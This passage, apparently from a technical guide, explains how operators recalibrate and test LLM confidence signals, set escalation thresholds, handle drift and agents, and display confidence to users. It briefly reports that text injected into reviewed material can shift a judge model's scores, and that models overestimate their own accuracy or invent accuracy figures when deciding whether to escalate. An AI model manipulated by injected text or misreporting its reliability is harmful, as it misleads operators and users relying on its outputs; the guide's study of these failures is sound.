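The plot compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The operator should draw one for all cases and one for each main type of request. Khan and Misri measured an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073, but the average over four question types was 0.143. Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options (94.7% average confidence, 72.2% accuracy) and underconfident on questions with three to five options (63.3% average confidence, 68.7% accuracy). These errors partly cancelled in the overall figure, and applying a single correction to all question types raised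 the ECE to 0.173.

Small groups can look badly calibrated by chance. To check for this, you can treat each confidence score as the true probability of a correct answer, randomly mark each case right or wrong with that probability, and compute the ECE. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large the ECE gets when calibration is perfect. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, with 25 questions, the simulated ECE exceeded 0.195 in 5% of the simulations. The group's measured ECE of 0.154 is below that, so it is not evidence of miscalibration.

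### Three ways to fit the mapping

**Platt scaling** passes the score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. For a raw confidence s,

recalibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × logit(s) + b)), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Software picks the a and b that make the checked outcomes most probable. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.6, for example, 95% becomes 71%. A simpler method, called temperature scaling, fixes b at 0 and adjusts only a.

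Platt scaling fits only two numbers, which limits how closely it can follow noise, but it can be badly wrong for scores outside the range of the checked cases. In the 100-answer example, the answers Signal B scored at 95% were right 96% of the time, and those it scored at 90% were right 44% of the time. A curve with a ≈ 4.6 and b ≈ −10.3 fits both points exactly, but it would convert a score of 80%, which none of the checked cases had, to 2%.

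**Isotonic regression** finds the best-fitting mapping that never goes down as the score goes up. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and the outcomes are wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The answer scored 0.70 is right but the one scored 0.80 is wrong, so the method merges them and gives both a value of 0.5. The mapped values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but here it predicts 100% accuracy for the top two scores from only two right answers.

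**Binning** sorts the cases into bins by score and replaces each score with its bin's accuracy. It is easy to explain, but the result depends on where the bins begin and end, and small bins give unreliable estimates. If eight of the ten answers in a bin are right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 44% to 97%.

Khan and Misri compared the methods by how many checked cases per question type they needed to cut the average ECE by at least 35%. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. The following table shows the average ECE over the four question types when they used all the cases:

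| Mapping | Tested on the cases used to fit it | Tested on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 |
| Binning | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 |

Binning and isotonic regression look perfect on the cases used to fit them, so the cases in the second half of the sample are needed to test them. The order of the methods in the last column isn't reliable. When Khan and Misri repeated the test with ten other splits of the cases, Platt scaling had the lowest average error (0.046) and the other three were nearly equal (0.074 to 0.078).

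Other comparisons support Platt scaling as a default for a single confidence score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found it the most consistent of the four methods for confidence expressed in words. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression differed by at most 0.03 in ECE, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

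Temperature scaling applied to a single confidence score can't move it from above 50% to below 50%, so it can't fully correct a model that states 90% confidence and is right 20% of the time. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small Llama model's stated confidence on factual questions had an expected calibration error of 0.568. Temperature scaling lowered the error to 0.302, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008. Platt scaling could reach an error that low by giving every answer nearly the same confidence, so the operator should also check whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

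The number of errors in the sample can matter more than the number of cases. In Ma, Schell and colleagues' *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 checked answers were enough to improve calibration substantially on three sets of mathematics problems, but the easier sets required more checked answers for a stable result. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of one easy set right and 35% of the hard set. A random sample of 50 answers would therefore contain about nine errors if drawn from the easy set and more than 30 if drawn from the hard one.

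If cases are scarce, the operator can divide them into five parts, fit the mapping on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been tested. Near-duplicates should stay in the same part. A harder test is to leave out all the cases from one source, such as one department's requests. When Khan and Misri left out one of their seven datasets at a time, the average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random splits, and calibration got worse on two of the seven.

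### What no mapping can repair

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that a mapping that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because each right answer still ranks above or below the same wrong answers. Isotonic regression and binning can change AUROC slightly because they give some different scores the same value.

An operator therefore needs a different signal if the current one, like Signal A, does not rank right answers above wrong ones, or if it gives confident errors the same top score as right answers.

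Separate mappings for different types of request are an exception, because they can reorder answers across types. Khan and Misri aimed for an error rate of 10% among accepted answers. With one threshold for all question types, the system could accept 6.9% of answers using the original scores and 46.3% after each type was recalibrated separately. Setting a separate threshold for each type on the original scores allowed 45.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from treating the types separately.

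A low AUROC based on only a few errors isn't enough reason to reject a signal. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested the entropy of five repeated answers on 130 prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made few errors, the AUROC was 0.643, with a 95% interval from 0.514 to 0.768.

### How many checked cases a claim needs

Suppose the test half contains 200 answers above the threshold, and four of them are wrong. The error rate is 2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. An operator who needs an error rate below 3% hasn't shown that the system achieves it.

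A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 accepted answers without an error support a claim of "below about 1%" with 95% confidence. In general, n accepted answers without an error support an upper limit of about 3/n at that confidence level.

The table shows how many accepted answers must be checked to support a claim with 95% confidence, depending on how many errors turn up:

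| Claim about the error rate | No errors | One error | Four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 | 89 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 181 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 913 |

These numbers count only accepted answers, so if the system accepts half of all cases, a random sample of cases has to be twice as large. A claim about Portuguese requests needs this many accepted answers in Portuguese. The operator should also fix the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the claim too optimistic.

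By this standard, the evidence for Signal B is too limited to decide whether to act on the group without review. Two errors in 50 answers give an accuracy of 96%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 99.5%. With the earlier costs, acting without review is worthwhile only when accuracy is at least 90%, and the interval extends below that.

The figures also depend on the operator choosing the threshold before looking at the test cases. Salem and colleagues picked the most permissive of 100 candidate thresholds that passed a test of this kind. The error rate should have exceeded the 10% limit in at most 5% of trials, but it exceeded the limit in 9% to 11%. A likely reason is that they tried many thresholds on the same cases.

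### Why a tested signal goes stale

A mapping can stop working even if neither the model nor the signal changes. In the 100-answer example, 48 of the 70 right answers and two of the 30 wrong ones scored 95%. Suppose the requests get harder and only 50% of answers are right, but the same shares of right and wrong answers still score 95%. Out of 100 new answers, an average of 50 × 48/70 = 34.3 right ones and 50 × 2/30 = 3.3 wrong ones would then score 95%.

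| Signal B | 70% of answers right | 50% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers in the higher group | 50% | 38% |
| Accuracy of the higher group | 96% | 91% |
| Accuracy of the lower group | 44% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |

AUROC stays the same because it compares right answers with wrong ones, however many there are of each. The signal still ranks answers equally well, but the old probabilities are no longer accurate. A display that still used the old mapping would show 44% beside answers that are right a quarter of the time, and the error rate among accepted answers would more than double, from 4% to 9%. With the earlier costs, acting on the higher group would still be slightly cheaper than reviewing it, but not if the overall share of right answers fell below about 47%.

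If only the share of right answers had changed, the operator could estimate the new share from the scores and correct the probabilities without checking any answers. Afrin and Shihab tried such a correction. It helped in simulations where only that share changed, but it made the probabilities worse in 49% of real moves between types of task.

They also prove that scores alone cannot guarantee calibration on new cases. For example, two services could give every new answer the same score, even though 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the scores must give the same probability in both, so it will be at least 25 percentage points off in one.

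### Domains, languages and prompts

Afrin and Shihab tested eight small models that judged whether answers were right, using eight kinds of task from mathematics to summarization. They fitted a Platt mapping on one kind of task and applied it to another. In 34% of these 448 transfers, the Brier score was worse than with no mapping. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 checked answers from the new task worsened the score in only 9% of cases. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

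Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one large commercial model in the study, showed the same pattern. Mappings from other tasks worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt mappings fitted on 16 local answers improved it by the same amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Li and Yang that about 50 local examples recovered most of the lost calibration. A small local sample can therefore be enough for a useful correction, but not for a strict claim about the error rate.

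Moving a mapping to another model can be far worse. Ma and colleagues fitted mappings on a Qwen model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems and applied them to a Llama model's answers to similar problems. ECE rose by 0.46 with isotonic regression and 0.66 with Platt scaling. ECE fell slightly when they applied mappings fitted on the Llama model to the Qwen model.

Calibration also differs between languages. Among Laya's questions with three to five options, confidence was 22 points too low in Japanese and 15 points too high in Arabic, though these groups were small. Some methods stay better calibrated when the language changes. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method trained to predict agreement between answers had an average calibration error of 0.08 when moved between groups of languages, compared with 0.14 for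 token probabilities.

A threshold can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate among a Qwen model's accepted answers exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. It never exceeded the limit when they used a separate threshold for each level of difficulty.

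Changing the prompt can be enough to make recalibration necessary. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of answers accepted fell from 67% to 36%. A more formal wording of the prompt had hardly any effect, but the operator would have had to test both prompts to know this.

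### New model versions

The most direct evidence on model updates comes from models that grade other work. Grades aren't uncertainty signals, but an operator relies on their scale and order in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to essay-grading models. All five changed how severely the models graded. Agreement with the reference scores clearly improved after two updates and worsened after two.

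*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen version mainly gave higher scores than the old one. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. It didn't do this on code reviews, so testing it only on those would have missed the problem.

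Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases before a new version goes into use. An operator can apply the same questions to a confidence score:

- If the scores have collapsed onto one value, don't use the signal.
- If the order of the cases has changed by more than it does between repeated runs of the old version, discard the old scores and test the ranking again.
- If only the scale has moved, fit a new mapping.

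The fixed set should include reference answers, not just old "right" and "wrong" labels, because the new model may answer differently. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse, and that no single signal predicts which ones.

Signals can also be manipulated. Earlier work cited by Zhang and Yang reports that text injected into the material under review can change a model's scores.

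### When to test again and what to audit

An operator should repeat the test after any of these changes:

- a new model version, including a silent update behind the same model name
- a new prompt, answer format or sampling setting
- a new source of documents
- a new group of users, a new language or a new kind of request
- a change in what counts as a right answer

Some changes come without notice, so the operator should also track the share of answers above the threshold. In the Signal B example, this share falls from 50% to 38%, a drop the operator could see without checking any answers. But a steady share doesn't prove that the signal is still reliable, because the accuracy of answers with the same scores can change.

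After launch, the operator needs to keep checking a random sample of accepted answers, because reviewers normally see only escalated cases and so miss confident errors. If a service handles 10,000 requests a week, accepts half of the answers, and gets 4% of the accepted ones wrong, 200 wrong answers a week go unreviewed. Complaints will reveal some of them, but users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

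Checking 100 random accepted answers a week would find about four errors on average if the error rate is 4%, or about nine if it rose to 9%. At the 4% rate, nine or more errors would still occur by chance in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year, so a single bad week is a reason to check more answers before changing the threshold. With smaller samples, the operator can combine several weeks, but detecting a problem will then take longer.

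Reviewers shouldn't know which answers the system accepted, so it helps to mix accepted and escalated cases in the same queue. It also helps to record each case's chance of being sampled. If reviewers check every escalated answer but only 2% of the accepted ones, each accepted answer they check has to count 50 times in any overall accuracy figure. A new mapping also needs cases from both groups, because its accuracy estimates for confident answers would be guesses if it were fitted only on escalated ones.

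## Use the signal to escalate, abstain or route automatically

An operator can use a tested signal in a rule that automatically acts on the model's answer, escalates the case to a stronger model, or abstains by telling the user that the system can't answer. Such a rule is worthwhile only if the signal finds the model's errors, escalation fixes them, and escalating selectively costs less than sending every case to the stronger model.

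### Errors the larger model can fix

Pishehvar and colleagues, who work at Cisco, tested this with two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The small version has 1 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion. Both answered 250 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The small model answered each problem ten times, and a simple version of semantic entropy measured how far its answers disagreed. The published accuracies imply this split:

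| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

Semantic entropy separated the small model's 157 errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.871. But escalating to the large model fixed only 50 of those errors, and entropy identified these 50 with an AUROC of 0.734. The small model's answers also vary on the 107 problems that neither model can solve, so high entropy doesn't show whether the large model would do better. On a second sample of 150 problems, the AUROC was 0.863 for all errors and 0.648 for those that escalation fixed.

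Training a classifier to predict when escalation would help may work better than relying on semantic entropy. The same researchers trained one on the small model's internal activations, and its AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.733 for semantic entropy. The gain is uncertain because the test had only 26 arithmetic questions, and the researchers apparently used the same questions to choose between designs.

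Even the imperfect signal improved accuracy. Escalating the 56% of GSM8K problems with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random. This was also higher than the large model's accuracy alone (48.4%), because the router kept some of the answers that only the small model got right. Of about 140 escalations, roughly 45 fixed an error, six replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 76 replaced one wrong answer with another. The measured gain is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best escalation rate using the same problems they tested it on.

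When neither model is likely to be right, abstaining or looking up the answer makes more sense than escalating. In a small trial with PopQA's questions about obscure facts, the large model got 28% right, the small one got 12% right, and both got the other 72% wrong. The first grading script checked only the last sentence of each reply, and it put the large model's accuracy at 12% and the small one's at 4%. If both models seem to fail on most cases, it is worth reading some of the replies before giving up on escalation.

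### Compare the signal with the question's difficulty

As the school and olympiad problems showed, a signal can get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones, which might be possible without running a model. This happened in Pishehvar and colleagues' artificial arithmetic test of 96 questions. Semantic entropy found the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which software can read from the question, gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling ten answers per question for semantic entropy had added nothing useful.

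On GSM8K, the measure of difficulty was the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.649, far below the 0.871 for semantic entropy. This was a demanding comparison for semantic entropy, because a real router wouldn't have the reference solution.

When the target is whether escalation helps, ranking questions from hardest to easiest can make difficulty look uninformative, because escalation may help only at medium difficulty, as in the earlier example with 30 questions. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore add a second version of the control, which scores each question by how often escalation helped on other questions of similar difficulty. They recommend comparing the signal with whichever version does better. On GSM8K, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.499 for useful escalations, both well below semantic entropy's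 0.734.

An operator can build a similar baseline from the length of a request, its category, or the number of amounts it mentions. If the uncertainty signal doesn't outperform this baseline on checked cases, the baseline is the better choice because it is simpler.

### Check what a perfect router would gain

Before adopting a signal, an operator can calculate the accuracy of a perfect router, which is right whenever at least one of the models is right. On GSM8K, a perfect router's accuracy is 57.2%, which is 8.8 percentage points higher than the large model's alone. Researchers call this difference the headroom.

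A large accuracy gap between the models doesn't guarantee that routing can improve much on the large model alone. On the artificial arithmetic test, the small model got 38.5% of the 96 questions right and the large one 65.6%. The small model was right where the large one was wrong on just two questions, so even a perfect router would have reached only 67.7%.

Pishehvar and colleagues treat low headroom as a reason not to run a full evaluation. That rule is too strict for an operator who mainly wants to save money. On the same arithmetic test, a perfect router could have left more than a third of the questions with the small model without losing any accuracy.

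### When sampling costs more than the large model

Sampling has to happen before the router can decide, so the operator pays for it on every question. Let k be the number of small-model answers, r the share of questions escalated, and γ the cost of one large-model answer, measured in small-model answers. The router costs k + rγ per question, while always calling the large model costs γ. The router is cheaper only if

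γ > k / (1 − r)

The router samples the small model ten times per question and escalates 56% of questions to the large model. It would break even only if the large model cost about 23 times as much as the small one. Judging by their parameter counts, the large model costs only about 12 times as much. If one small-model sample costs one unit, the router costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question at that ratio, 39% more than calling the large model every time.

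Pishehvar and colleagues then repeated the test with fewer samples:

| Policy | Escalated | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the large model | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |
| 10 samples, semantic entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
| 5 samples, semantic entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5 samples, entropy and token probability | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 3 samples, entropy and token probability | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |

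Using five samples detected the small model's errors about as well as using ten (AUROC 0.865 and 0.862), while using three did worse (0.791). The best saving is about 18%. The accuracy gains over the large model are at most nine problems, and the researchers compared many settings on the same 250 problems, so it is safer to assume accuracy is about equal.

Parameter count is also only a rough guide to cost. Generating several answers to one prompt in a single call can be cheaper than making separate calls, and the price ratio between two commercial models may be very different from 12. An operator should compare costs using real bills and account for the extra waiting time. Signals that need only one answer have a much lower break-even point, about 2.3 at the same escalation rate. But the token probability of a single answer predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.647.

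Another way to avoid sampling is to look up similar past questions and see which model got them right. With 150 stored GSM8K questions, this used about 6.8 units per new question and detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.607. It predicted whether the large model would be right with an AUROC of 0.908 on artificial arithmetic but 0.518 on GSM8K. The researchers expected this drop because arithmetic questions that look alike are almost always equally hard, which isn't true of word problems.

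### Models that decide for themselves when to escalate

Many automated systems prompt the model to ask for help when it is unsure, without using a separate uncertainty score. This leaves the threshold to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models use in practice.

The models made yes-or-no predictions about real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included a statistic, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved, so the researchers knew how accurate a prediction based on it would be. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The implied threshold is the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, as estimated by a fitted line.

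Under Chow's rule, each threshold is right for one particular ratio of costs:

| Model | Implied threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

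A threshold over 100% means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the statistic were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. An operator who switched from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini without changing the prompt could therefore see far fewer escalations and far more unreviewed errors. The thresholds are only rough summaries, because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

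The researchers also removed the statistic and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). On average, GPT-5 mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy (80% versus 78%), but for individual case types it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments.

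Two models were also tested with a prompt stating that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often they correctly chose between acting and escalating:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs added | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

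The rows without costs aren't a fair test of the models, since nothing in those prompts indicated the right threshold. But even with the costs, the statistic and extra reasoning, GPT-5 mini made the wrong choice in about one in eight cases.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated these mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt and calculating the expected cost of acting. The model then chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including one it hadn't trained on. When the prompt didn't give the accuracy, however, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. With errors costing four times as much as escalation, only 48% to 68% of its choices were then right.

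The training had taught the model to apply a formula, not to estimate its own accuracy. Ordinary software can apply the formula without training. A safer design therefore takes the answer from the model and the probability from a recalibrated signal, and uses software to compare that probability with the threshold. The model can still report a specific obstacle, such as a missing document, as another reason to escalate.

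### Content moderation with a price on review

Bachar and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict whether a model's moderation decision was right. The regression used the probabilities of the possible labels, the model's stated confidence, and the codes it gave to flag missing evidence or a gap in the policy. They trained the text version on about 3,500 checked decisions.

Combining the signals improved ranking a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. On text, AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. For most models, the label probabilities contributed the most. Removing stated confidence raised the reported costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Having the models reason before answering made them more confident and worsened calibration, so the researchers left that step out.

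The reported savings are large, but they depend on the cost formula that counts each caught error twice. The published numbers make it possible to estimate the real costs. The text test contained 150 errors per model, and trusting every decision cost $127, so an error cost about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. For GPT-4o mini, this gives:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Reported cost | Corrected cost |
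|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Combination | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $122 |

The combination caught nearly as many errors as the single signal and needed less than half as many reviews. But after correction, it saved only about $5 compared with no review, not $89. With the same correction, the combination costs about as much as no review, or more, for the other six models tested on text.

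One reason is that the researchers tuned the threshold with the faulty formula, so the system reviewed too many cases. Another is that reviews were expensive. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the decisions in the table would cost about $68 with the single signal and $55 with the combination, both far below $127. An operator should therefore compare every escalation rule with reviewing nothing and with reviewing everything.

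The gains were weaker on a set of 1,500 videos in 12 languages, where the regression had only about 800 training cases. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the reported cost was lowest with no review ($42), even though the formula favours review. It was $45 with the combined signals and $80 with any single signal.

### Risk rankings without a safe cut-off

Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to turn plain-language requests into commands for a network switch. A single character can change what a command does. For example, a command ending in "mac-limit 10" lets ten devices use a port, while one ending in "mac-limit 1" lets only one. The 198 test requests ranged from clear to very vague. They measured confidence as 1 minus the normalized entropy of up to 30 sampled commands, counting only identical commands as the same.

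With no extra context, 20% of the commands were right. The score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56 to 0.59 in three of the four settings, so it was useless as a probability. It was somewhat better at ranking the commands. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, about 59% of the commands kept would be wrong, compared with 80% under random selection. When the prompt included a template for the command, these figures were about 18% and 33%.

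This ranking can help an engineer decide which commands to check first, but the researchers say it doesn't support a fixed threshold for automatic deployment. Recalibration could correct the scale but would not expose wrong commands that the model repeats in every sample. The accuracy figures may be slightly too low because any command that differed from the single reference answer counted as wrong.

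Better context helped much more than extra samples. Adding the template raised accuracy from 20% to 67%. Using five samples instead of 30 changed the improvement over random ranking by less than 3 percentage points.

When a command was held back, token entropy gave some indication of what to ask the user. High entropy on values such as port numbers tended to mean that the request had left something out. The rank correlation was 0.85 when the prompt included the template and about 0.4 to 0.5 otherwise. High entropy on the command's fixed keywords was more weakly associated with an unclear task description (0.36 to 0.54).

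In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish sorting cases for review, which mainly requires a signal that ranks cases usefully, from automatic control, which requires a threshold that means the same thing over time.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent can fail a task even if nearly every step is reliable. Suppose each step has a 98% chance of being right when all earlier steps were right, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, for 20 steps and about 36% for 50. To reach 90% over 20 steps, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Agents that notice mistakes and try again can do better.

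It is tempting to multiply an agent's confidence scores to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show why this can fail even when every score is perfectly calibrated. Imagine two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. Multiplying the two scores gives 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is

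p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two 90% steps and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 85.5% instead of 81%.

Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation in both models they tested on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, so multiplying the steps' average success rates made the agents look less reliable than they were. An agent's stated confidence can still make it look more reliable than it is. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

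A single calibration figure for all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. An operator should therefore measure calibration separately at, say, steps 5, 20 and 40, and report how many runs reached each step, because the later figures will be based on fewer runs.

An early mistake can also make a later answer look certain, as when the agent in the earlier example picks the wrong customer account, so a warning is useful before the mistake spreads. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a staff member asks an assistant about buying a laptop for a contractor, but the policy passages the assistant finds cover only employees. A check at that point can prompt the system to search again or ask someone.

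Shi and colleagues argue that later steps need the alternative answers from earlier steps as well as a confidence score. Their method, LProp, passes on a list of weighted candidate answers and revises the weights as new evidence arrives. On yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, it predicted Qwen3 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.796, while four earlier methods scored between 0.508 and 0.704. On StrategyQA, which needs several reasoning steps, it scored 0.687, while the earlier methods scored between 0.462 and 0.601.

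These were controlled handoffs between small models, not complete agent tasks, and LProp needs training and access to the model's internal activations. A simpler version that works with any model is to record "probably account 4417, possibly 4471, not verified" instead of only "account 4417", so that a later step can check which number is right.

False alarms add up over many steps. If a signal wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the alarms are independent, it will interrupt 64% of flawless 20-step runs. It is usually better to check only at a few important points, such as before the agent saves a fact that later steps will use.

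### Actions that cannot be undone

Two actions that are equally likely to be wrong can need different treatment. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. They define the value of intervening as the expected outcome with the intervention minus the expected outcome without it.

The probability also has to cover everything the action depends on. Suppose an agent sends an email at step 20, after 19 steps that were each 98% reliable. The score for the last step may be 99%, but the chance that the whole chain is right is only about 67%. A 99% threshold on the last step would still let the email through. Before such an action, the system should check the recipient, the amount and other critical facts against the original request or record rather than the agent's own notes.

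Operators also tend to have few past cases of any one irreversible action. If an agent has made 40 large payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the same 95% confidence level. If that is too high, a person should approve each payment until enough checked cases show that the agent is more reliable.

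## Show a user how confident the system is in the whole answer

When a user, rather than software, makes the decision, the operator must choose what to show beside the answer. A confidence display can affect users' trust (what they think of the system), their reliance (how often they follow its answers) and the accuracy of their decisions. An effect on one isn't evidence of an effect on the others. For example, users may follow more answers without getting better at telling which ones are correct.

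### What people assume when they see no signal

Users form an impression of an AI system's confidence even if the operator doesn't display a confidence level. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge the confidence of others. In the first, 113 participants watched an agent pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. They believed the agent was a robot in some rounds and another person in others, but the same rules generated its behaviour in both. The average rating was 54 for the robot and 46 for the person. Participants also rated agents that chose faster as more confident, and speed had a stronger effect on the ratings of robots.

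A system's past performance also affects how confident people think it is. In another experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then set the accuracy of both to 65%, but participants still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident. The difference between machines and people also appeared in a quiz about countries' populations, but it was not significant when the agents judged emotions in faces. None of the agents was a chatbot, so the size of these effects may differ for written answers.

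Brief delays can also make a chatbot's responses seem more thoughtful and useful, according to research described in NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*. Response time depends partly on things like server load, so users who treat it as a sign of quality may overrate or underrate an answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured what people do when an answer comes without any warning. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. Some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

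| Share of questions declined | No payment, without AI | No payment, with AI | Payment, without AI | Payment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with payment reminders and no ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

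In the experiment with confidence ratings, unpaid participants rated their confidence in their own answers at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Their accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to answer wrongly where they would otherwise have been right.

The payments made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and 17% of their answers were right instead of 10%. But under this payment rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Based on the published averages, people without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question and people with AI about 6.4 cents.

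The researchers chose questions to make the model fail, so these figures don't show how much harm an ordinary chatbot does. When a system is usually right, it can be sensible to follow it instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. But the experiments do show that many people don't become cautious on their own when the advice is bad, so an operator who shows no signal can't count on users to notice the doubtful answers.

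### How people read "85% confident"

A percentage beside an answer can mean different things to different people. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study by the University of Copenhagen and Meta, Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight regular users of AI tools in the United States, aged 16 to 29. They showed participants mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with confidence displays such as "85%" or "high".

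Some participants took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the text that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several participants switched between meanings during the same interview.

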